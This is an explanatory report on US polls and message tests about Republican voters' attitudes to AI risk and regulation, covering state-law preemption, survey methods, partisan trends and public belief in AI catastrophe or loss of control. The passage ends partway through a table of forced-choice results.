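# How Republican voters respond to different arguments about AI risk: polls and message tests

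## Who is being polled, and how a message is tested

Since 2025, pollsters, advocacy groups and academics in the United States have been asking Republican voters what they fear from artificial intelligence (AI), and testing which arguments make them more willing to regulate it. Some voters worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Others worry that China will overtake the United States, that chatbots will harm children, or that software will take their jobs. An advocate can offer any of these fears as the reason for the same law. A message's frame is the aspect of an issue it presents as the reason to care. "Test AI models, because a rogue one could shut down the power grid" and "test AI models, because they talk to your children" are messages for the same policy with different frames.

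Saying that a frame "moves" Republican voters can mean three things: they agree with a statement about AI, they change their opinion after hearing an argument, or they choose a candidate because of that opinion. Votes also depend on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, so a Republican may want strict rules for AI and still vote based on the economy. *Over a third of Trump's 2024 voters skipped midterms* (Yeni Şafak, 2026) reports that when the polling firm J.L. Partners studied the November 2026 midterm elections, a third of voters picked the cost of living or the economy as what drove their vote, and no other issue got more than 9%.

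### The fight over state AI laws

The question became practical when Republican leaders in Washington tried to preempt state AI laws, which means using a federal law or order to block states from making or enforcing them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on such laws as part of President Donald Trump's tax and spending bill. On July 1 the Republican-led Senate voted 99–1 for Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's amendment to remove it, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). The Republicans who broke with their leaders argued that the moratorium would endanger jobs, infringe on the rights of states and let realistic fake videos spread, The Markup (2025) reported.

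After a second attempt in Congress also failed, Trump ordered the attorney general in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the commerce secretary to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws conflict with national AI policy. His stated reason, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was the cost to companies of complying with laws that vary by state.

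Some Republicans thought this was bad politics. NOTUS (2025) reported that Chapin Fay, a party strategist, warned congressional leaders in a memo against "tying ourselves to a historically unpopular tech industry". It also cited a poll in which more than 40% of Trump voters opposed blocking the states. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman from Florida, also disliked a blanket moratorium but doubted that anyone would vote against Republicans over it. Much of the polling since then tests which of them is right about how voters behave.

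The split in the party continued through 2026. In February the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate to oppose a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans. The bill did not pass. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), though the result of one local race cannot show that AI was the deciding issue. In October, 61% of Republicans in a poll of likely Georgia voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).

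Congress had still not passed a statute preempting state AI laws by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats had by then won both chambers in the midterms, and that one sponsor of a leading House bill was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

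### Who counts as a Republican voter

Any figure about Republicans depends on who counts as one, and the simplest way to decide is to ask people. In 2026, 28% of American adults called themselves Republicans and another 15% said they leaned toward the party, according to Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (2026). Including leaners therefore makes the group about 50% larger. Pew includes them because they think and behave much more like the partisans they lean toward than like independents who lean the other way. The AP-NORC Center (2026) also includes leaners, and its May 2026 poll of 1,117 adults had 412 Republicans, with a margin of error of 5.9 percentage points for that group.

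A sample of adults includes many people who don't vote. Turnout in 2024 was 64%, and 45% of nonvoters were Republicans or leaned Republican, according to Pew Research Center's *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*. Some pollsters therefore start from registered voters. Fox News (2026), for example, draws names at random from a national voter file. Others narrow the sample further to likely voters, which each pollster defines differently. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution counted people as likely voters if they had voted in at least one of three recent elections, said they were registered, and said they would definitely or probably vote in November.

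Another common method is to group people by their 2024 vote rather than their party. This includes independents and former Democrats who chose Trump, as well as some people who now regret voting for him. By May 2026, 19% of those who reported voting for Trump viewed him unfavorably, up from 10% in February 2025, according to PRRI's *How Dissatisfied Trump Voters View the State of the Country* (2026). In the J.L. Partners study, 35% of Trump's 2024 voters sat out the midterms and 8% switched to Democratic candidates. "Trump voters" in a poll from late 2026 are therefore less uniformly supportive of Trump and his party than they were a year and a half earlier.

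Think tanks have also used mixed definitions of "Republican." Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, count 2024 Trump voters and conservatives who did not vote as "Republican-aligned." Arm and Knee (2025), in *The New GOP*, a survey for the conservative Manhattan Institute, include all 2024 Trump voters and all registered Republicans. They divide this coalition into longstanding supporters (65%) and newcomers (29%). Among longstanding supporters, 70% said they would definitely back a Republican for Congress in 2026, compared with 56% of newcomers. A definition that includes more newcomers will therefore make "Republicans" look less attached to the party.

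"Conservative" is a poor substitute for "Republican". In Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026), 77% of Republicans called themselves conservative, but so did 27% of independents and 8% of Democrats. Independents are also the largest group, at 45% of adults, compared with 27% for each party. By these figures, roughly four in ten conservatives do not call themselves Republicans.

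Some polls also single out supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. The polling company YouGov asks, "Do you identify as a MAGA Republican?" The share of Republicans who said yes rose from 38% in September 2022 to 62% in May 2026 (Brookings, 2026), though it fell below half several times during 2025 (YouGov, 2025). The views of "MAGA Republicans" on AI can therefore shift because people join or leave the group, even if nobody changes their mind. MAGA supporters can also answer differently from Republicans overall. In a CNBC poll, 29% of MAGA supporters would support an AI data center within ten miles of home, compared with 24% of all Republicans and leaners, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

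### Six ways to test an argument

A message test is a study that shows people one or more messages and measures how they rate the messages or how their views change. Many polls that advocates cite as proof that a message works are not message tests. To illustrate the differences, suppose a state legislator proposes a bill requiring an outside laboratory to test any powerful AI model before a company releases it. She has two messages for Republican voters. One uses a China frame and says that Beijing's hackers can turn an untested model against us. The other is about children and says that companies should not try out new chatbots on your kids. The bill and all the percentages about it below are invented.

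**Agree/disagree items.** Her pollster reads out one statement, "Powerful AI models should pass a safety test before release", and 80% of Republicans agree. She learns that few of them object to the idea. But the statement mentions no downside and no alternative, and some people will agree with almost anything a pollster reads to them. The respondents also haven't heard an argument, so she can't tell from the 80% whether either message persuades.

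**Forced choices.** Now the pollster offers two positions: require the test even if it slows American companies down, or let companies decide so that America stays ahead. Support falls to 58%. This is a better guide to how the bill would fare in a real debate, because respondents had to give something up. But the result depends on the alternative offered. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of likely voters chose to ban a local data center when the other option was a data center without AI-specific rules. When the other option included mandatory safeguards, 38% chose the identically worded ban. A forced choice also measures an opinion that people already hold or form on the spot, and does not isolate the effect of hearing a message.

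**Ratings of messages.** The pollster next shows both messages and asks how convincing each one is. Of the Republicans, 75% call the China message convincing and 70% the one about children. People are now reacting to arguments, but they can find an argument convincing because they already agreed with its conclusion. Toscano and Stone used a similar method, showing voters quotations about AI from five public figures and asking whether they agreed. They removed the names to keep feelings about the speaker out of the answers, and randomized the order so that the first quotation had no advantage. Neither step shows whether reading a quotation changed anyone's mind.

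Campaign pollsters sometimes ask respondents about a bill, read them messages about it, and then ask about the bill again. This at least records any change in their answers, but the change may come from the messages or from respondents guessing what the pollster hopes to hear. If respondents heard several messages in a row, nobody can tell which one changed their answers.

**MaxDiff.** Ratings tend to bunch together, as 75% and 70% do. Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, spreads them out by making people choose. Each respondent sees a small set of messages, perhaps four out of ten, picks the most and the least compelling, and then does the same with other sets. A simple score for a message is:

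(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times it appeared

If the China message appears 1,000 times and respondents pick it as most compelling 450 times and least compelling 100 times, it scores (450 − 100) / 1,000, or 0.35. If the message about children appears equally often and is picked as most compelling 350 times and least compelling 150 times, it scores 0.20. Many firms fit a statistical model to the choices instead of counting them. The legislator gets a clear ranking, but it doesn't show whether any of the messages work, since one would rank first even in a set of ten useless messages.

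**Dial tests.** A small group, say thirty conservatives, watches a speech and turns a dial up or down to show approval or disapproval. The readings might rise at "Beijing" and fall at "outside laboratory". Speechwriters like this method because it shows more precisely than any other on this list which words to cut. It is hardly stronger evidence of persuasion than asking people to rate a message, since it records moment-to-moment approval in a small group that may not resemble Republicans at large.

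**Randomized experiments.** Finally, the pollster randomly assigns Republicans to read the China message, the message about children, or, in the control group, nothing about AI. Everyone then answers the same question about the bill. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average except in what they read, so the message explains any difference beyond chance. If 55% of the control group support the bill, compared with 56% of those who read about China and 61% of those who read about children, the estimated effects are one point and six points. The China message barely raised support even though it came first in the ratings and the MaxDiff, perhaps because the people who liked it already supported the bill or took the threat from China as a reason to develop AI faster.

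Experiments are expensive because effects are usually small and detecting them takes many respondents. With 500 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of about six points. Experiments are also artificial, since people read one message once, with no opponent answering it, and respond within minutes. The effect may be gone in a week, and support for a bill in a survey does not necessarily translate into votes.

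Toscano and Stone asked respondents whether a hypothetical candidate's position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Each respondent saw one candidate, a Democrat or a Republican chosen at random, who held one randomly chosen position: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but the answers are people's own forecasts of their behavior, which Toscano and Stone themselves advise treating with caution. The design also compares policies, so it doesn't show which argument for a given policy works best.

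### Who pays for the polls

Several of the main pollsters have no AI bill to promote. Pew Research Center is a nonprofit that takes no policy positions. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, pay for AP-NORC's polls. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly run the Fox News poll. The news agency Reuters publishes polls with Ipsos, a commercial research company. These organizations want figures that readers of any party will believe. They mostly measure existing opinion, so they supply many of the baselines but few of the message tests.

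YouGov is a polling company whose many clients include *The Economist* and advocacy groups, so its name on a poll is little evidence of who chose the questions. It usually draws respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys.

Much of the research on these arguments comes from groups that want a particular answer. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for binding rules on advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington for AI safeguards and against broad preemption. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that promotes marriage and family life, published Toscano and Stone's survey and has repeatedly warned against preemption. Toscano and Stone disclose the institute's position and say they worded their questions as neutrally as they could. They add that several respondents complained of a bias in favor of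 the AI industry.

Democratic-aligned firms such as Blue Rose Research and Data for Progress look for messages that help Democrats win, so they have most reason to study Republicans who might vote for a Democrat. The AI industry has its own campaign groups. The best known, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. It wants one national framework instead of separate state laws. All of these sponsors can get helpful results without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask and which alternatives to offer, and by not publishing disappointing surveys.

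## What Republicans say about AI before any message is tried

Most Republicans already want the government to do more about AI. They are less united on this than Democrats, and they are split almost evenly on whether AI is a good thing. Advocates need to know these starting views before they test messages, because when most Republicans already hold a position, there are few left to win over.

### Concern about AI in daily life

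Pew Research Center has one of the longest polling records on attitudes toward AI. Since 2021 it has asked adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest survey, conducted June 22–28, 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points for the full sample (Pew Research Center, 2026). The party figures below include people who lean toward each party and come from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026).

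| Year | Republicans: more concerned | Republicans: equally both | Republicans: more excited | Democrats: more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 40% | 14% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 41% | 13% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 31% | 9% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 35% | 10% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 39% | 11% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 40% | 10% | 56% |

The 2021 row is slightly less comparable than the others because that year Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained what they do.

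Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats until 2024. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that the two parties were equally worried by June 2025. A year later, Democrats were more worried for the first time, by seven points.

The share of Republicans who are mainly concerned about AI has fallen ten points since 2023, but the share who are mainly excited has risen by only one point. Nearly everyone else moved to the middle answer, equally concerned and excited, and people who give that answer may still want strict rules. The fall was steepest among conservative Republicans, at 14 points. Pew Research Center found no significant change among moderate and liberal Republicans.

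Republicans are almost evenly split in their overall opinion of AI. In April 2026, 53% of Republican registered voters viewed it favorably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavorably, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 51% of Republicans called AI good for society and 47% called it bad, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A larger share, 57%, called it good for them personally.

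Polls give mixed evidence on whether Republicans are warming to AI. In a Harris poll that Axios (2026) published in May, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Pew, which asked Republicans one question in both June 2025 and June 2026, found almost no change in their answers. The results may differ because people are poor judges of how their own opinions have changed, but both could also be right if other Republicans became more negative over the same period.

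### The speed of AI and what government should put first

In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, according to *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. Among all adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

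YouGov (2026) had found Republicans more worried a few months earlier. In its May 29–June 1 poll for *The Economist*, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly, while 28% of Republicans said the pace was about right. In January, Fox News (2026) asked 1,005 registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development. Six in ten said it was moving too quickly, and Republicans were less likely to say so than Democrats.

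AP-NORC also asked how important various AI goals should be for the government. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many gave protecting workers the same rating. Most Republicans and most Democrats rated both goals this highly. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high importance to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China, while Democrats were more likely to give high importance to limiting environmental harm. Among all adults, 45% gave high importance to competing with China.

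Respondents rated each goal separately, so a Republican could call both human control and the race with China very important without saying which should take priority. The Politico Poll of September 2026 came closer to asking that. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump voters in particular put weight on keeping America's lead.

### How much regulation Republicans want

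In a May 2026 poll, 77% of Republicans said AI regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, as did 83% of Democrats and 82% of independents (Fox News, 2026). The poll interviewed 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, about 40% of whom were Republicans or leaned Republican. With some 400 people in each party, the six-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is close to what chance alone could produce.

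The question made caution the easy choice. In the wording published by Fox News (2026), respondents chose between protecting public interests "even if it slows innovation" and promoting innovation "even if it increases risks to the public". Few people want more risk to the public, whereas slower innovation is a vague drawback. The 77% therefore shows that Republicans do not want innovation promoted at whatever risk to the public, but it is a poor estimate of how many would support a particular law.

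The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked more plainly whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In its June and July 2026 poll, published in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 58% of Republicans said too little, 31% about the right amount and 9% too much. Among Democrats, 80% said too little. The poll had 1,320 respondents, including 515 Republicans and people who lean Republican. People content with current regulation could answer "about the right amount", so the question is less likely to inflate the demand for regulation. The answers don't show which rules people have in mind.

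In the October poll of likely voters in Georgia, 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted more government regulation, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The University of Georgia interviewed 1,000 people by telephone on October 7–15. The national poll used different wording but also found that about six in ten Republicans supported more regulation.

Few Republican voters want no regulation. Only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 said the federal government should stay out and let the market decide, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May. About three quarters wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to work out. Those two answers are very different in practice, and a White House that opposes strict rules could claim the second as its own position. Trump voters were evenly split on the technology itself, with 42% saying its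 benefits outweigh its risks, 42% saying the reverse and 16% saying they didn't know.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, took the results as a sign that voters want a moderate approach. "They don't actually want to shut the whole thing down," Ball told Politico. The low support for no regulation fits an earlier poll from December 2025, in which about one in ten registered voters across all parties said AI should not be regulated at all, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

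More Republican voters want the federal government to lead on regulating AI than want the states to, which offers some support for preemption. In the Politico Poll, 59% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set the rules and 24% preferred the states. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March who should "take the lead", and 47% of Republicans named the federal government, 15% named the states and 37% were unsure. But neither question was about blocking state laws, and a voter can want Congress to lead and still want Utah or Florida to act while Congress does nothing. In the May Fox poll, 81% of voters gave state governments some or a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI.

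### Wanting rules from a government they doubt

Many Republicans who want more regulation doubt that Washington can provide it. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 61% of Republicans and leaners had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). A smaller share, 53%, had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

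An earlier Pew survey found more trust, but it worded the question differently. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively and 38% did not, as Anderson and Bishop reported. The survey also asked about the European Union, which 33% of Republicans trusted, and China, which 81% distrusted. People who judge their own country beside China may answer partly out of national loyalty, while a question about "the U.S. government" brings to mind Congress and federal agencies. The two questions are too different to show that Republicans lost trust between the surveys.

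Pew asked the same question in 2024 and 2026, and the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two polls, which probably explains much of the change in both parties.

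CBS News also found Republicans generally divided on whether government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately, while most Democrats and independents doubted it. In January, the Fox News poll found that 36% of all voters were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Opponents of an AI law can use this doubt to argue that even if AI is dangerous, Washington would regulate it badly.

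### Where Republicans differ from one another

Republican voters' views on AI vary with their attachment to Trump. According to the Politico article, 55% of Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement said the administration had done enough to make sure the United States leads the world in AI, compared with 43% of other Trump voters. The MAGA voters were also less likely to expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates (42% compared with 51%).

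The two groups also differed on whether to prioritize AI safety or beating China. Among the other Trump voters, 54% wanted to make sure AI is safe and well regulated even if China develops it faster. MAGA Trump voters split 42–42 between that and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Politico's article gives no sample size for either group, so gaps of around ten points are best taken as a sign of how the groups differ, not exactly by how much. But the same pattern appears in three questions, which makes it less likely to be chance than a gap in only one.

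The same answers show how much the 77% in the May Fox poll depends on its wording. Support for caution falls to about half, or less, when caution means that China develops AI faster. One poll counts Republicans and the other counts Trump voters, but that slight difference alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

MAGA supporters also have more faith in the federal government to regulate AI. In January, 57% of them were confident that it could do so properly, as were 55% of Republican men and 52% of people who called themselves very conservative. Fox News listed these as the main groups with a confident majority. The list included Republican men but not Republicans as a whole, which suggests that Republican women are more doubtful.

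The difference is smaller on whether they like AI. In April, 57% of MAGA Republicans viewed it favorably, four points more than Republicans overall. Since MAGA supporters make up much of the party, the gap between them and other Republicans must be wider than four points, but the Fox News article did not give a figure for other Republicans.

Age differences among Republicans are harder to judge, because most published figures combine the parties. In the May Fox poll, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those 65 and over. Yet the Los Angeles Times reported that people under 30 were more worried about AI's speed than people 60 and over. Young people may be wary of AI and still reluctant to slow innovation. Neither result shows what young Republicans think, since they are a small part of any sample of 1,000 voters and Fox shows results only for groups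 of at least 100.

### Is AI a partisan issue?

Advocates of regulation often say that AI is one of the few issues on which the parties agree, and much of the evidence above supports them. Majorities in both parties say that AI is moving too fast, that government has done too little and that protecting the public should come first. In a survey of 1,033 registered voters by the communications firm Narrative Strategies, Republicans and Democrats also picked similar concerns from a list. Fake content and scams were chosen by 58% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats, and unsafe use by children and teenagers by 46% and 48%.

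Voters also don't strongly associate the issue with either party. In a March NBC News poll, 20% said Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% said Democrats, while 33% said neither was good at it. Each party's share was lower than on any other issue in the poll, according to The Greek Courier (2026). AP-NORC found in September that only about half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten said neither party was.

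Republicans may be less detached from their party on AI than the AP-NORC poll suggests. In Fox's April poll, 84% of Republicans said their own party would handle AI better, and 13% chose the Democrats. The polls probably differ because AP-NORC respondents could reject both parties, while nearly everyone in the Fox poll chose one. A Republican who has little faith in the party on AI may still prefer it to the Democrats, and voters have to make that choice in an election.

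The parties differ much more when a question names Trump. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reported a 24-point gap between the parties on whether government had done too little to regulate AI. The same survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat Trump beat in 2024, would have done better or worse than him in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. By this measure, AI is less polarized than older issues, though the gap is still very large.

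Agreement also depends on which harm the pollster names. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in June and July what impact AI would have over the next ten years in six areas. The shares expecting a negative impact were:

| Area | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 65% | 74% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 57% | 66% | 9 |
| Employment and jobs | 50% | 66% | 16 |
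| Accuracy of news and information online | 45% | 57% | 12 |
| Environment | 37% | 58% | 21 |
| Education and skills | 33% | 46% | 13 |

Republicans worry most about privacy and children, the issues on which they differ least from Democrats. They are much less worried about the environment, a traditional Democratic cause. The October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found a similar split on inequality, with 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk that AI would increase it, compared with 66% of Democrats. A message that leads with climate or inequality therefore starts with less Republican concern than one about privacy or children, though it would not necessarily persuade fewer Republicans.

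Republicans are also hopeful about some uses of AI. In the spring round, 57% in each party expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries, and only 13% of Republicans expected a negative one.

AI is therefore nonpartisan in the sense that majorities in both parties lean the same way, but the Republican majorities are smaller. More Republicans usually support regulation than oppose it, but figures for all adults overstate Republican support, often by about ten points. In the summer Annenberg survey, 68% of adults said government had done too little, compared with 58% of Republicans.

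### Did a party gap open during 2026?

Democrats have become more worried about AI than Republicans, as headlines announced in September, but much of the change came before 2026. The change can only be dated by comparing answers to the same question over time, so the table below leaves out comparisons between different pollsters. The rows on concern, jobs and confidence come from Pew Research Center, with the confidence figures taken from its chart on the subject. The rest come from the two rounds of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey. A positive gap means that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to give the answer.

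| Answer | Dates compared | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | June 2025, June 2026 | 50 → 49% | 51 → 56% | 1 → 7 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | August 2024, June 2026 | 70 → 68% | 58 → 75% | −12 → 7 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 2024, February 2026 | 70 → 61% | 54 → 74% | −16 → 13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024, February 2026 | 60 → 53% | 59 → 65% | −1 → 12 |
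| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March, June–July 2026 | 53 → 58% | 77 → 80% | 24 → 22 |
| AI's impact on the U.S. will be negative | February–March, June–July 2026 | 38 → 36% | 45 → 41% | 7 → 5 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | February–March, June–July 2026 | 39 → 54% | 57 → 69% | 18 → 15 |

The Pew questions show a clear partisan reversal since 2024. Most of the change on concern and jobs came from Democrats. Republicans' level of concern has barely changed since 2025, and their views on jobs have barely changed since 2024. The earlier fall in Republican concern began while Biden was still president, with a drop from 59% in the summer of 2023 to 55% in August 2024, so Trump's enthusiasm for AI in office cannot explain all of it.

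Annenberg asked three opinion questions in both rounds, and the party gap did not widen on any of them between February and July 2026. Of the roughly 1,300 people in each round, 1,241 took part in both, so a change in who answered can explain little of the result. The five-point rise in Republicans saying "too little" could be chance, but it gives no support to the idea that Republicans were turning against regulation.

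Republican opposition to building data centers nearby rose by 15 points in about four months, more than chance would explain and slightly more than the rise among Democrats. Trump's push to expand AI infrastructure evidently did not prevent this. The question was about construction "in your area", so respondents may have been worried about noise, water or electricity bills rather than about AI. In the October poll in Georgia, 47% of Republicans opposed more data centers in general.

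The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is moving too fast may have widened over the summer. It was 5 points in YouGov's poll around the start of June and 22 points in AP-NORC's at the end of September, with nearly the same wording. The pollsters recruit respondents differently, and AP-NORC counts independents who lean toward a party as partisans, while YouGov reports independents separately. But if one pollster's respondents were simply more worried about AI, both parties should differ in the same direction. Instead, AP-NORC's Democrats were 5 points more likely than YouGov's to say AI was moving too fast, and its Republicans were 12 points less likely. A real widening is therefore plausible, but confirming it would take a second poll from either pollster.

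## Catastrophe and loss of control

Some advocates urge Republicans to support AI rules by warning that AI could escape human control or that people could use it to kill on a large scale. This catastrophe frame has three versions. The extinction version holds that AI could wipe out humanity. The loss-of-control version makes the smaller claim that people could be unable to stop an AI system, which might cause extinction but might also do no more than hack a company or shut down a power grid. In the weapons version, the AI follows instructions and the danger comes from the person giving them, such as a terrorist who uses it to design a virus.

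A voter who finds a machine takeover silly may still worry about terrorists using AI. In September 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

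Those figures cover adults of every party, and Republicans are probably less worried. In a poll for *The Economist* on September 18–21, 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 53% of Democrats, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

### How many Republicans think AI could end humanity

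Between a sixth and three quarters of Republican voters accept some version of the claim that AI could cause human extinction, depending on how strongly the question states it. The table below draws on four polls. YouGov polled registered voters in August 2023. The Politico Poll of September 13–15, 2026 had 2,064 respondents, grouped by their 2024 vote. In October 2026, Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI regulation, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, according to Common Dreams (2026). The figure for conservatives comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

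| Answer | Who gave it | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | Republicans | August 2023 | 78% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Trump voters | September 2026 | 61% |
| AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity | Republicans in three states | October 2026 | 54–60% |
| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | Conservatives | September 2026 | 44% |
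| There is at least a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity | Trump voters | September 2026 | 34% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Trump voters | September 2026 | 17% |

The October poll's statement about the possible end of humanity is very easy to accept. The wording is only that AI "could eventually pose a risk", so a Republican who puts the chance at one in a thousand, a century from now, can honestly agree. In Iowa, 59% of Republicans agreed, as did 60% in Michigan and 54% in Ohio. The shares among all likely voters were slightly higher, at 65%, 61% and 60%. The sponsors also wanted to show that money from the AI industry hurts candidates. About three in five Republicans said they would be less likely to support someone funded by the industry's campaign groups, which is close to the share who agreed with the statement about risk.

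Politico's question is more informative because it offered degrees of risk. Among Trump voters, 27% saw a moderate risk, 17% saw a significant risk and 17% thought destruction almost certain. Among Kamala Harris voters, 72% saw at least a moderate risk, but the share who thought destruction almost certain was also 17%. The poll took place while current and former employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, were in the news for warning that AI could kill everyone, which may have raised the figures for both groups.

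People may say they are "concerned" about extinction either because they think it likely or because it would be terrible, however unlikely. In a separate YouGov survey about technology in general, 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. That is not far below the 44% of conservatives who were concerned about AI in particular, so part of the fear may be a general unease about technology.

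The YouGov question on AI is still useful for measuring change. In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, despite three years of warnings and much more capable AI. The higher figure for Republicans in the August 2023 poll isn't evidence that their concern later fell, because that poll's question was only whether AI could someday be a threat.

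Voters who fear extinction also do not always support a pause. In the Politico Poll, 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 40% wanted it to continue and 16% didn't know. Since 61% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, at least one in six Trump voters saw that risk but did not choose a pause. Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%.

### The AI Policy Institute's survey

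The largest set of published questions about catastrophe and regulation comes from the AI Policy Institute, which surveyed 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in panel on June 10–11, 2026. The sample included 339 self-described Republicans and 368 people who had voted for Trump, according to the institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026). The Republican figures have a wider margin of error than the full sample's 4.2 points, and they exclude independents who lean Republican.

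The institute's best-known results come from three agree/disagree items. Among Republicans, 83% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 83% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 82% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Agreement among Democrats was only one to five points higher.

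These are weak measures of support for a law, because they mention no downside. The item on Congress also combines a claim about the danger with a claim about what to do, so a Republican who wanted Congress to act as a precaution could not say so without also agreeing that the risk is serious. In the questionnaire printed in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), all three items come after questions that mention cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, so respondents had been thinking about disasters for several minutes before they reached them.

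It's also unclear what kind of off switch people want. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that it did not specify a mechanism, and describes several possibilities: the government could license access to the specialized chips that powerful AI needs, a company could cut off customers' access to its model, or someone could shut off power to a data center. A Republican who supports shutting off the power may oppose federal licensing of access to chips.

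The forced choices are better evidence. The table lists them by how many Republicans chose the first option.

| First option | Second option | Republicans: first | Republicans: second | Democrats: first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 77% | 9% | 82% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 69% | 18% | 64% |
| Formal safety review before release | Light-touch oversight | 64% | 24% | 76% |
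| Required government review | Voluntary review | 62% | 24% | 70% |
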